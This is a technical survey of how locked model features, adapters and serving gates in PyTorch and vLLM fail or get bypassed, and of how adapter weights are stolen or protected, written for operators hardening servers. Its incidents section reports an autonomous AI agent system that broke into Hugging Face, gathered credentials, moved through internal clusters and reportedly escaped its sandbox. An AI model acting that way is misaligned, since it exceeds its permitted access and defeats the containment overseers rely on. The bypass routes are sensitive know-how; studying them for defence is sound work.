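Engineers often speed up a PyTorch model with torch.compile, which traces the model's computation and produces a faster program. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023), the compiler used to leave hooks out of the compiled program but now includes those that exist when compilation happens. By default, it does not check afterwards whether anyone has added, changed or removed a hook, because such checks, called guards, take time on every run.

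Whether a lock works therefore depends on the order of operations. If an engineer compiles the model before attaching the gate, the compiled program may run without the gate, possibly with no sign of it in the logs. The program may also keep running a hook that an engineer has removed or replaced, for example after a leak of the server secret. Constable gives two ways to avoid these problems. Developers can install hooks before compiling and leave them unchanged, or they can set skip_nnmodule_hook_guards to False, which makes PyTorch notice changes and recompile but runs somewhat slower. The default is sensible for a hook that only prints debugging information, but the slower setting is worth using for a lock unless the operator can be sure that nobody changes hooks on a running server.

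Serving engines often go further and record the work of the graphics card. Normally the main processor, which runs the Python code, sends the card one operation after another. A CUDA graph is a recording of those operations that the card can replay in one go. Replay is fast because the Python code does not run again, but this also means that a gate written in Python is skipped.

*Numerical Errors*, part of NVIDIA's guide to these recordings, demonstrates the effect with a small function that adds two numbers on even-numbered steps and subtracts them on odd-numbered steps. NVIDIA records the function at step 3, so the recording contains only the subtraction branch. At step 4 the function should add, but the replay subtracts again, without an error message.

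A gate that uses an ordinary Python condition to choose between scrambling and unscrambling would freeze in the same way. If the engine made its recording during a keyless warm-up request, every user would get scrambled output, and the operator would hear about it within minutes. If it made the recording during an authorised request, every later request would replay the authorised branch, even without a key, and paying customers would notice nothing wrong.

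K-OTG's random transforms have a similar problem. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for PyTorch CUDA Graphs* says that a replay does not regenerate random numbers from the main processor, which is where Khan generates the transforms. A recording that included this step would reuse one transform for every request, removing the protection that fresh transforms are meant to give. Authorised answers would stay correct because the frozen transform and its frozen inverse would still cancel.

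Hooks can also fail to run at all when a recording is replayed. In another demonstration, NVIDIA converts a small model with make_graphed_callables, PyTorch's function for turning a model into replayable recordings, and then attaches a counting hook to the outer container and to each of the three layers inside it. One run of the model should trigger all four hooks, but only the container's hook runs, because the replay never calls the inner layers. PyTorch does not allow hooks to be attached before the conversion, so an engineer who follows the permitted order will have hooks that fail silently. K-OTG's scrambling hook could fail this way because it sits on the output layer, which is usually an inner layer.

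The two main repairs are to keep the gate outside the recorded part of the computation, where ordinary Python still runs, and to do all of its work on the graphics card. For the second, NVIDIA suggests computing both branches and selecting between the results with a number in the card's memory, which the main processor updates before each replay. In a gate, that number would be the authorisation flag, and the transform would also have to be in memory that the server overwrites for every request. Computing both branches wastes some arithmetic, but not much for K-OTG, because the transform takes little compute compared with the rest of the model.

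NVIDIA also advises developers to compare the recorded version with an ordinary run on the same inputs. To test a gate, those inputs have to include requests that should fail, because authorised prompts alone would produce matching outputs whether or not the recording included the gate.

### Running a gate inside vLLM

An operator who serves a model with vLLM cannot simply attach K-OTG's hook. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard package does not support reading or altering a model's internal states. The paper presents a plugin, developed at IBM, that can capture these states for analysis, for example to detect prompts that try to hijack the model, or change them during generation to steer the answers.

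Version 1 of the plugin came out in November 2026 with three workers, components that it adds to the process running the model. Two capture states, one steers, and none performs K-OTG's transform. By default, the workers build their operations into the recorded graphs. A worker can also install ordinary PyTorch hooks, but those run only in eager mode, where vLLM doesn't use recordings and is slower. An operator who wants K-OTG on vLLM therefore has to either rewrite the scrambling as an operation that fits into the graphs or run the whole server in eager mode.

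The steering worker comes closest, because it changes hidden states, but its conventions suit experiments better than locks. Ko and colleagues let a request override the steering method, strength, layers and vector set in the configuration file. This helps a researcher try several settings on one server, but in a gate it would let the person the gate is supposed to stop change its settings. A lock built on this code should take its settings only from the server and discard any sent with a request.

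The gate also has to be maintained as the plugin changes. Version 0 replaced vLLM's standard worker with a modified one. Version 1 injects code into the existing worker and requires the newer of vLLM's two model runners, which carry out each step of generation, so a gate written for version 0 will need changes. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's code repository, also offers different routes for offline batches and live serving, and several ways to store the captured data. A gate that worked in an offline test may therefore not have run under the settings that customers use.

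Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, explain that a Python hook makes the graphics card wait for the main processor, which breaks the engine's optimisations and can force it onto a slower path. Their alternative, HookPoint, is a small module that a developer places inside the model, so it becomes part of the computation. It starts a copying operation on the card itself. On vLLM, they install it as the model loads, before the engine records its graphs, so every replay includes it.

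HookPoint copies a state without changing it, so it is not a lock. But it shows that code in the middle of a model can run on every pass of an optimised engine with little slowdown. When Yu and colleagues collected seven kinds of internal data from every layer in offline batches, HookPoint slowed generation by 3.6% on average, compared with 46.9% for PyTorch's own hooks. In live serving, an earlier version of the IBM plugin made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. Ko and colleagues report only a small overhead for version 1, which keeps the recorded graphs.

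These tests copied large amounts of data off the card, which K-OTG does not do, so they do not predict how much a gate would slow a model. But they explain why engineers under pressure to speed up a server look at hooks early. Khan's version makes the model about 40% slower, and the quickest way to recover that speed is to turn it off.

A lock would need to reverse two other features of HookPoint. When an operator disables a HookPoint, it passes its input through unchanged. This suits a monitoring tool because the service keeps running, but in K-OTG a hidden state that passes through unchanged is unlocked. The "best-effort" policy, under which the system stops observing some requests when it is overloaded, has the same problem. If a gate skipped requests under heavy load, an outsider could try to get past the lock by overloading the system.

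The way Yu and colleagues implement that policy is more useful. Before each step, the main processor writes a list of the requests to observe, and the graphics card reads it from memory during the replay, so the list can change from step to step without a new recording. The same method could pass authorisation flags and transforms into a recorded gate.

### Requests that go round the gate

Even a hook that always runs protects only the requests that pass through it with truthful information about the user. The vLLM server has several other ways in, and some of them don't check the API key. The table is based on vLLM's security guide.

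| Way in | Does it require the API key? | What it allows | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| /invocations | No | The same text generation as the protected addresses | Let the proxy pass only named addresses |
| /update_weights | No | Changing the model's weights while the server runs | Block it at the proxy |
| gRPC port (a separate connection for other programs), off by default | No, and the traffic has no encryption | Text generation | Keep it on a private network behind a firewall |
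| Loading and unloading adapters at runtime, off by default | Yes | Adding, replacing or removing adapters | Leave it off, or restrict it to administrators |
| /collective_rpc, in development mode only | No | Running arbitrary methods on the engine | Never enable development mode in production |
| Addresses that plugins add | Only under the protected prefixes, unless the plugin has its own check | Whatever the plugin's developer programmed | Enable only plugins that someone has reviewed |

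The damage an open address does depends on where the parts of the lock are. Suppose an operator of K-OTG puts the key check and the early return in a proxy that applies them only to addresses under /v1. A request to /invocations skips both and reaches the model. If the hook is working, it scrambles the hidden state, and the outsider gets nonsense. If an upgrade has also removed the hook, the adapter's training is the only part of the lock left. Either mistake alone might go unnoticed for months because the other safeguard would still stop outsiders.

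With service gating, the lock can fail even when the hook works perfectly, because anyone who can reach the engine directly can fill in the role. The engine should therefore accept connections only from the service that sets the roles, and that service should delete any role in a user's request before adding its own.

A gate just before the output layer also covers only computations that use that layer. The unprotected addresses include interfaces for pooling, classifying and scoring text. Pooling usually returns numbers computed from the hidden states, so a server that offered it for a locked model could release unscrambled states without running the hook. An operator who only needs to serve text can block all of these interfaces at the proxy.

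### Adapters, plugins and caches

All three designs put part of the lock in adapters, but vLLM lets the client choose the adapter by name. A client of a K-OTG server could request the base model and so avoid the adapter trained to print the marker. If an operator built key-token routing on such a server and left the choice to clients, a client could bypass the router by naming the revealing adapter. The proxy can prevent this by ignoring the client's choice and setting the model name in each request.

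When an operator enables runtime loading, any client with an API key for generating text can also load and unload adapters, because vLLM's server checks the same key for both. In a design like that of He and colleagues, where the adapter is the lock, unloading it unlocks the feature. vLLM's adapter manual also describes an option to replace an adapter while keeping its name, which suits training methods that update an adapter continuously. If someone used this option on a locked server, a log that records only adapter names would not show the change. vLLM warns against runtime loading in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment, and operators have even less reason to enable it on a server whose adapters enforce the lock.

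In vLLM, plugins that add web addresses stay off until the operator names them in the VLLM_PLUGINS setting. But vLLM also has general plugins, which run in every worker process, and the server loads every installed one unless the same setting limits them. Installing a package can therefore put new code alongside the gate without anyone enabling it. The vLLM project tells operators to review the two kinds separately.

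The setting can also disable the lock. If the gate is a general plugin, it may load only because VLLM_PLUGINS is unset and the server loads every plugin. An operator who later sets VLLM_PLUGINS to tighten security, but forgets to include the gate, removes the lock. The list should name the gate, and the operator should confirm after each change that the gate has loaded.

If a plugin takes over the address where the operator checks keys, requests to that address still succeed, but their keys are no longer checked. vLLM suggests inspecting the server's list of addresses after it starts and choosing plugins that keep their own addresses under a separate prefix.

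The cache directory needs the same protection as the program. vLLM saves compiled models and other files there, and later loads them without a cryptographic check that they are unchanged. Some of the formats can run code when the server loads them. A compiled model may not contain the gate, so anyone who can write to this directory can influence whether the lock exists at the next start. vLLM advises operators to give only the owner of the server process access to the directory, and to copy cache files between machines only when they come from a trusted build pipeline.

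Isolation matters most when a model runs on several machines. By default, vLLM does not secure the traffic between them, and PyTorch's distributed component accepts connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM uses this component even on a single machine, where it may listen on every network interface. If the model's layers are spread over several machines, the traffic includes hidden states. K-OTG doesn't scramble anything until just before the output layer, so an eavesdropper would see these states unscrambled. vLLM recommends a dedicated network for these machines and a firewall that admits outside connections only to the API server's port.

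### Failing closed

A strict proxy and an isolated network make it less likely that a request will bypass the gate. If one does, the result depends on how the lock fails. K-OTG fails open. The underlying model produces good answers and the gate spoils them, so a request that bypasses the gate gets a good answer.

An operator can set the server to release an answer only after evidence that the gate ran for that request. In a simple version based on the counting hook in NVIDIA's demonstration, the gate adds one to a counter each time it runs. The server compares the counter before and after each pass of the model, and if the count has not changed, it returns an error instead of the answer. This would catch a direct call to forward, a hook that the compiler left out, a weight file in the wrong program and a plugin that did not load.

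In another of NVIDIA's examples, a counter kept in ordinary Python rises to 4 while the function runs normally, then stays at 4 through every replay because replays skip Python. A server with such a counter would refuse all requests as soon as it began to use recorded graphs, even if the recording included the gate's own operations. Refusing requests keeps the model locked, but an operator facing an outage may be tempted to disable the check. NVIDIA's remedy is to keep the counter in the graphics card's memory, so that the recording includes the addition and every replay repeats it.

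The counter shows that the gate ran, but not that it took the right branch. A recording made during an authorised request would move the counter on every replay and unscramble every answer. The gate could therefore also store the role it applied to each request in the card's memory. The server should withhold the answer if that role is missing or differs from the one the login system approved.

Even the early return should let a request through only if the server has confirmed its role or matched its key. It should block all other requests, including those whose lookup crashed or timed out. K-OTG's early return blocks only requests that have neither a role nor a key.

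These measures guard against accidents and outside users. Someone who can edit the serving code can also edit the counter. Detecting such a change requires attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which code is running.

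## What does someone gain by copying the adapter files?

A hook, a counter or a router works only on the server that runs it, so someone who copies the model's files to another computer doesn't have to defeat it. How useful the copy is depends on what the operator put into the adapter. The adapter's size partly determines whether anyone notices the copying.

### How large is an adapter?

Take an adapter for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that Khan locked. According to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, it has 28 layers that work on hidden states of 3,072 numbers. Each layer has four attention matrices, which let a token draw on the tokens before it, and three larger matrices, together called the MLP, which process each token separately. Khan's adapter corrects both groups. At rank 16, the correction to a matrix takes 16 numbers for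 each of its rows and columns, which gives these totals:

| Matrix | Rows + columns | Numbers at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 3,072 + 3,072 | 98,304 |
| Attention: key | 1,024 + 3,072 | 65,536 |
| Attention: value | 1,024 + 3,072 | 65,536 |
| Attention: output | 3,072 + 3,072 | 98,304 |
| MLP: three matrices | 8,192 + 3,072 each | 540,672 |
| One layer | | 868,352 |
| All 28 layers | | 24,313,856 |

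The adapter takes up 48.6 MB at 16 bits (two bytes) per number. The base model has about 3.21 billion numbers, and the weights file in osllmai-community's *Llama-3.2-3B*, a public copy, is 6.43 GB. The adapter is therefore about 1/130 the size of the base model.

Khan does not state the rank, so 16 is only an example. The sample configuration in vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* also uses rank 16, but it corrects only the query and value matrices, so its adapter would take up only 9 MB for this model. Shaaban and Elmahallawy counted 12.16 million numbers in their own rank-8 adapter for Llama 3.2 3B, which is half the total in the table, as expected for half the rank. In their counts, the gap also widens as models grow. A rank-8 adapter has 0.45% as many numbers as the base model for Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.27% for Qwen3 8B.

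### Why an alarm for large transfers misses it

Some security teams look for stolen weights by watching for unusually large transfers out of the network, which can work for a whole model. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's test machine produced 1,858 tokens per second running Llama 3.2 1B with 32 requests at once. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 640 MB of answers a day. The 6.43 GB model file equals ten days of that traffic and would stand out if it left in one night. The 48.6 MB adapter equals less than two hours of it, and a busy server's traffic can easily vary by that much from day to day.

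If the base model is public, a thief can download it from the same site as everyone else, so there may be no large transfer to catch.

Logging who opens the file is more useful than measuring how much data leaves. A server usually reads an adapter file when it starts or loads the adapter, so a read by another account or at an odd time is suspicious whatever the file's size. Logging does not help against someone who already controls the serving program, because that program is supposed to read the file.

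### Enabling and restricting adapters

An enabling adapter adds something the base model lacks, such as skill at a company's own tasks or knowledge from its private records. A thief who copies the adapter and has the base model has the finished product, and needs no key unless the operator trained one into the adapter. The thief also doesn't have to guess the base model, because vLLM expects a small configuration file beside each adapter that names the base model and lists the rank and the matrices the adapter corrects.

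A restricting adapter makes a capable model refuse, so someone who copies only the adapter gains almost nothing. The base model needs protecting, since an outsider can reach it by copying its weights or by finding a server that runs it without the adapter.

An operator with an enabling adapter has to stop people from reading the small adapter file, while an operator with a restricting adapter has to make sure that the adapter is always loaded and guard the large base model file.

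### Key-token routing: the key is not in the file, and a thief does not need it

In key-token routing, the revealing adapter is clearly an enabling adapter. The server deletes the key from the prompt before the adapter runs, so a thief can load the adapter on another computer without a key. Even if the weights reveal nothing about the key, as Shaaban and Elmahallawy argue, that protects only the key and not the private details.

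Their threat model excludes this attack, because they assume the attacker cannot see "weights, adapter parameters, hidden activations, or server-side logs". Replacing a stolen key does not stop a stolen adapter from working, because the adapter never depended on the key.

A thief who copied the adapter files would get the same results as someone with the correct key. On the Enron emails, an attacker using the revealing adapter picked the right date from a list of candidates 78% of the time, compared with 22% for an attacker served by the sanitising adapter. The attack needs the model's probabilities, which a thief can compute but an API user does not see.

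Generating text and searching it for private details was slower. Shaaban and Elmahallawy recovered 3 genuine details from the court cases with 500 samples, 21 with 5,000 and 46 with 15,000. The count was still rising when they stopped, and a thief with a private copy could keep sampling with no rate limit and no log. But 46 was only 7.5% of the details the researchers were looking for. Only 2% of the personal details the model printed at that stage were genuine, so a thief with no other source to check against could not easily tell which ones were real.

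Operators can limit how much one stolen file exposes by training a separate adapter on each dataset. Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained separate revealing adapters on court cases, Yelp reviews and Enron emails. The court-case adapter identified names in the court cases 29% of the time, but in the reviews only 7% of the time, about as often as the sanitising adapter did. Separate adapters help only if they are stored in different places with different permissions, since otherwise an intruder can copy them all at once.

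A lower rank also weakens the attack somewhat. With the correct key, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at rank 4 and 35% at rank 16. Shaaban and Elmahallawy label these as results on court cases, but the rank-8 figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for Yelp reviews, so the label is probably wrong. A smaller adapter presumably also learns less that is useful to authorised users, but they did not measure this at each rank.

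The sanitising adapter is a less serious loss, particularly if the operator trained it with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee applies to the adapter's numbers, so it still holds if someone steals the file. Shaaban and Elmahallawy used ε = 8.03, which means that adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to e^8.03, or about 3,070, plus a small allowance. This guarantee is weak in theory, though the membership attacks they tried did no better than guessing. It also covers one record at a time, so a person who appears in many records has less protection.

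### K-OTG: a mixture of both

In K-OTG, the same adapter improves the model's summaries and makes the model output the blocking marker when a request has no role key. Khan leaves it to the operator to prevent theft of the adapter.

In Khan's experiments, a thief would gain little beyond better summaries, because the base models are free to download. A company that trains an adapter on its own code or documents could lose much more.

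A stolen K-OTG adapter has some protection because it was trained to answer only after a role key. But the adapter may have memorised the keys. Khan keeps them out of the tokenizer files, yet trains the adapter to predict the next token in sequences that begin with a key. Khan's description suggests that this objective covers the key's own tokens, which would give the adapter many chances to memorise them. Khan does not test for this. Operators can avoid the problem by leaving the key's tokens out of the training objective. Even then, a thief may be able to train the refusal away, as others have done with password-locked models.

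### Feature-locking adapters: the danger is the model without them

He and colleagues train adapters that restrict a model, and a stolen one has two minor uses. If the base model is public, the thief can assemble a private copy of the locked model and practise prompts on it, as He and colleagues did in their tests. The thief can also undo a merge. If an operator gives a partner a model with the refusals added to its weights, anyone who has that model, the adapter and its scaling factor can subtract the refusals and recover the unlocked model, apart from rounding errors.

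A more likely failure is that the base model runs without its lock, which can happen without any theft. Dynamo is NVIDIA's system for running vLLM and similar engines on many machines, called workers. Its manual has a troubleshooting entry for requests that return the base model's answer instead of the adapter's. The suggested checks are that the model name in the request exactly matches the adapter's name, including capitalization, and that the worker handling the request has loaded the adapter. In installations where one group of workers reads the prompt and another writes the answer, both groups need the adapter.

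With an enabling adapter, this fault is an annoyance: users get a generic answer and complain. With a restricting adapter, it gives them a paid feature for free, and few will report it. An operator should therefore configure each worker to refuse requests until it has confirmed that the right adapters are loaded.

Merging the adapters permanently into the served copy removes this risk because the worker then has no unlocked model to fall back on. This requires one full copy of the model for each combination of locked features, so it makes sense only for a large group of clients with the same restrictions, such as free-tier users.

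### Where copies accumulate

An adapter is usually stored in more than one place. Dynamo can fetch adapters from a local folder, Hugging Face or S3, Amazon's online storage service, and each worker keeps what it downloads in a cache folder. When an operator declares a new adapter, Dynamo loads it on every worker that runs the matching base model. With ten such workers, there are at least eleven copies, one in storage and one in each cache.

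The defaults in such systems mostly favour convenience. One of the manual's examples moves the cache to a folder under /tmp, which every account on an ordinary Linux machine can enter, so the permissions on the files decide who can read them. Another setting, intended for local test servers, allows unencrypted connections to the storage server, which would let an eavesdropper on the network copy the adapter in transit. The workers also hold the credentials for the storage service, and an intruder on one worker could use them to fetch other adapters unless the operator has limited them to the files that worker needs. NVIDIA explains how to unload an adapter but does not mention whether this also deletes the cached file, so an operator who withdraws an adapter should check.

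| Place | How a copy gets there | What the operator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry, such as a private page on Hugging Face | Engineers upload it so that servers can fetch it by name | Who holds access tokens, and whether the page is really private |
| Shared storage | Workers load adapters from a common folder or bucket | Read permissions, encryption in transit, and a log of reads |
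| Cache on each worker | The serving software saves every download | File permissions, and deletion after unloading |
| Training folder | Training saves intermediate versions, and engineers choose the best | Deletion of the versions that nobody chose |
| Backups | Shaaban and Elmahallawy recommend versions and secure backups, so that operators can undo a bad change | The same restrictions as for the live file |
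| Merged model | An engineer adds the adapter to the base weights | The same restrictions as for the adapter |
| Quantised model | An engineer stores the numbers with fewer bits to save memory | The same restrictions as for the original |

Merged and quantised copies are easy to overlook because they no longer look like the adapter. A merged copy of Llama 3.2 3B is as large as the base model, has a different name, and contains everything the adapter learned. Its size gives little protection against copying, because subtracting the public base weights leaves only the adapter's contribution, which fits in a small file.

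Quantising a merged copy to 4 bits per number shrinks it from 6.4 GB to about 1.6 GB, usually with a small loss of quality. It also changes the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. A scanner that identifies stolen files by fingerprint finds only exact copies, so it would miss the quantised version and even the same weights saved in a different format.

An operator therefore needs a list of copies as much as a list of permissions. Encrypting the stored files protects the copies in several of these places, but a server still has to decrypt an adapter to use it.

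### Leaks of restricted weights: LLaMA and Miqu

The two best-known leaks of restricted weights came from people who had been given access to them. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, an ancestor of Llama 3.2, to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta sent takedown requests but could not recall the copies already downloaded. That July, it released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence.

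In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised version of an older Mistral model. The leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its own model. Such a watermark can help trace a leak but does not stop anyone from running the copy, and Miqu stayed online.

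Neither large file sizes nor access controls prevented either leak, because the recipients were supposed to download the files. An operator who gives adapters to customers or partners takes the same risk with a much smaller file.

### Intrusions and leaks in 2026

The 2026 cases involved other kinds of access, but some of their causes could also expose an adapter. In March, Anthropic accidentally published nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content management system made uploaded files public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The files included draft announcements of a new model, and the report does not mention any weights. A storage folder with a similar default would also publish any adapter saved in it.

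In April, members of a private online forum used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). They had guessed the model's online location with the help of information from a breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The access controls failed, but an owner can end this kind of access by closing the account, which would not stop someone who had copied the files.

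In July, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, where many organisations keep their models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited flaws in its data-processing system. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It gained access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but when it published the disclosure it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Fortune (2026) later reported that the system was OpenAI's technology and had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

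Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. This was sensible for operators with a private adapter on the site, even without evidence of theft, because anyone who has a token with read permission can download the file.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that a team searching for surveillance equipment had found a hidden recording device in one of its offices on September 30. It was plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The authorities charged an engineer with attempting to intercept conversations, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. To avoid disrupting the FBI's investigation, it had limited his access gradually before dismissing him, according to Khaleej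 Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

OpenAI made its statement about its weights roughly two weeks after the device was discovered, while the FBI was still investigating. The reliability of such a finding depends on what the company logs. A program that copies hundreds of gigabytes leaves more evidence than an engineer who opens a 49 MB file needed for the job.

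### How often does theft happen?

These cases are not enough to answer that question. LLaMA and Miqu are famous because the people who had the weights published them. Someone who wants to use a stolen model quietly, or to sell it, has good reason not to publish it. The owner may never notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Suppose two thefts become public over some period. There were about four in total if half of all thefts come to light, or about a hundred if only one in fifty does. The public record isn't enough to tell which figure is closer. Calculating a theft rate would also require a count of the organisations that hold restricted weights, and nobody publishes one.

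The cases also do not measure the risk to adapters in particular, since none involved a confirmed theft of one. Adapters may be less tempting, because most are specialised and few outsiders know they exist, but they are easier to take unnoticed. The theft of a small company's adapter would probably never make the news. An operator can learn more from the causes, which included authorised recipients, a contractor's account, a public default setting and stolen credentials. Any of these can give someone an adapter without an attack on the model's lock.

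## Can the weights be altered so that a copy is useless without the key?

An operator who cannot rule out theft can try to make a stolen file useless. Encryption does this for a file on disk. Several research designs go further and damage or disguise the weights themselves, so the file is still defective when loaded. K-OTG offers no such protection because its transform never alters the stored weights.

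### Encryption stops protecting the weights when the model runs

A standard cipher such as AES turns a weights file into data that looks random. A thief without the key learns little more than the file's size, and owning a similar public model does not help. But a graphics card cannot run a model on weights encrypted this way, so the server has to decrypt them first, and the readable weights stay in memory while the model runs.

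Phone apps show the problem clearly, because many contain a model and anyone can examine an app on their own phone. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the attacks. Researchers have built several tools that find an app's model in memory after the app has decrypted it, and one of them, DeMistify, does this automatically for large numbers of apps. Some developers make extraction harder by using their own encryption and model formats. A design called MMGuard makes the model work only with a key tied to the app, but Huang and colleagues point out that the code that creates and checks such a key also runs on the attacker's phone.

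An operator that runs the model on its own servers is better protected, because an attacker has to break in before reading the memory. Encryption then stops an attacker who can only read files, because a copied backup is useless unless the key is stored beside it. Encryption does not stop someone who controls the serving program.

Homomorphic encryption would in principle solve the problem, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. According to Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, it is often too slow for a language model that has to answer promptly.

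### AdaLoc: removing the most influential weights

Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc for owners who distribute a model and keep updating it. In each layer, AdaLoc scores every neuron, a unit that computes one of the layer's outputs, by adding up the absolute values of the weights that feed it. A neuron with weights of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 scores 1.8. The highest-scoring 5% of neurons become the key, because large weights tend to have a large effect on the result. The selection needs no training data, so an owner can lock a finished model.

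Wang and colleagues did not test AdaLoc on Llama 3.2 3B, but 5% of that model's 6.4 GB of weights would be about 160 million numbers, or 320 MB at 16 bits each. That is more than six times the size of the rank-16 adapter described earlier.

Older locks are built around the model's existing weights, so they often fail when the owner trains the model further and those weights change. According to Wang and colleagues, unauthorised users of earlier key-based schemes still got up to 87% accuracy after such updates. AdaLoc avoids this by freezing every weight outside the key and training only the key. The locked file never changes, so the owner sends customers a new key instead of a new model. On every benchmark, updating the key alone matched or beat retraining all the weights.

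Old keys do not expire, because each key works on the same locked file. A customer who keeps last year's key can still use last year's model.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on image classifiers and on language models such as BERT, which they evaluated on text benchmarks, not on writing answers. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, accuracy without the key was 1.02%, about the same as the 1% expected from random guessing.

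They also give a theoretical argument, based on an upper limit on how much a network's output can vary. The limit depends on the variance of the weights in each layer. Removing the largest 5% of a layer's weights lowers that variance by at least 5%, so with L layers the main term of the limit falls to at most 0.95ᴸ of its original value, which is 0.6% for 100 layers but 54% for 12. A model whose outputs all shrank by the same factor would still rank its possible answers in the same order, so the argument does not prove that a shallow model becomes useless, and the measured accuracy is better evidence.

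The 1.02% figure is for a locked copy that nobody has tried to repair, although AdaLoc's threat model allows the attacker to retrain it. A thief needs only values that work about as well as the missing ones. Wang and colleagues may therefore overstate the difficulty when they cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network.

Wang and colleagues assume a secure key store, but the model also needs protection while it runs. Unlocking writes the missing weights back, which puts the complete model in memory. Unless the hardware protects it there, someone could copy it without the lock.

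### LoREnc: moving part of the base model into the adapter

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a company that puts its own base model and adapters on customers' phones. It damages the base model and uses the adapter to repair it.

It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns and sorts them by strength. LoREnc takes the strongest few patterns in a layer's weights W, four by default, and calls their sum L. Ahn and colleagues prove that removing these patterns changes the matrix more than removing any other set of the same size. The phone stores what is left:

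W̃ = W − L

If BA is the original adapter, the new adapter has to supply L as well:

B̃Ã = L + BA

Adding this to W̃ gives W + BA, the same result as the undamaged base model with its original adapter. But anyone who copied both files could do the same addition. LoREnc therefore decomposes the new adapter too, and withholds its strongest patterns, K_B K_A, as a key in protected hardware. The phone stores the remainder, B′A′, and an authorised user's phone adds all three parts:

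W̃ + B′A′ + K_B K_A = W + BA

Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 5 and its second by 1, and the adapter adds 2 to the second multiplier, so the finished layer multiplies by 5 and 3. LoREnc removes the 5 from the stored base model, which then multiplies by 0 and 1. The new adapter adds 5 and 2, and the 5 goes into the protected hardware. Without the key, the phone multiplies by 0 and 3 and loses the first input.

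The stored adapter has the same rank as the original, which makes it harder to notice that it is locked. LoREnc also rotates the adapter's matrices at random, without changing their product, to remove traces of the decomposition. With four patterns per matrix, the key for the matrices that the rank-16 adapter corrects in Llama 3.2 3B would take up only about 12 MB.

Ahn and colleagues measured the perplexity of the damaged base models on WikiText-2 without the adapters. It rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, but did not change for authorised users of the adapters. The damaged GPT-2 continued a sentence about a video game by repeating the letter "a" and a quotation mark. The damage to GPT-2 was still much milder than the damage to Llama 3, leaving it about as uncertain as if it were choosing among fewer than 200 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its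 vocabulary.

Removing the same number of patterns can therefore damage one model far more than another. Sana, a compact image generator, still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes after LoREnc removed four patterns per layer, and its pictures became meaningless only when LoREnc removed 16. An owner has to test each model to choose how many to remove.

LoREnc protects a base model only if the owner has kept that model private. GPT-2 and Llama 3 are convenient for testing, but anyone can download undamaged copies, so a company whose adapter builds on a public model gains nothing from damaging its own copy.

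### How much can retraining repair?

Ahn and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They retrained locked copies with one pass over sets of 100 to 100,000 samples, then measured the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its caption. The original model scored 0.267. For comparison, they also locked the model with NNSplitter, an older design that alters very few weights (2,295 in this test) and uses hardware to store the secret needed to restore them.

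| Samples used for retraining | LoREnc, 4 patterns removed | LoREnc, 64 patterns removed | NNSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.135 | 0.267 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.251 |

Retraining on 1,000 samples removed NNSplitter's lock. LoREnc resisted retraining much better, and Ahn and colleagues stress that its score stayed well below the original even after 100,000 samples. But at the default setting, retraining recovered about three quarters of the score that the lock had removed, and the score was still rising. A thief could also make more than one pass through the data.

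Removing 64 patterns limits recovery to about 40% but makes the model 28% slower on a phone. Removing four slows it by 0.2%. Ahn and colleagues do not report a retraining test on a language model, and they claim practical resistance, not cryptographic security.

Retraining also unlocked the earlier password-locked models. The NNSplitter result gives reason to doubt AdaLoc but does not refute it, because AdaLoc removes a much larger share of the weights. It does show that a low score right after locking is weak evidence of how long the lock will last. An owner who wants to rely on such a lock should retrain both a locked copy and the best public model on as much data as a thief could plausibly collect. If the public model performs better, the stolen copy has little value.

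### Hiding the weights from the processor that uses them

If a phone or server adds the missing weights in ordinary memory, its owner can read them there. Weight obfuscation tries to prevent this by splitting the work between a trusted execution environment (TEE), which holds the secrets, and the graphics card. The TEE usually has too little memory or speed to run a large model. The card is fast, but the device's owner can inspect its memory, so the TEE gives the card disguised weights W′ instead of the real weights W. For an input X, the card computes XW′, and the TEE converts the result into XW.

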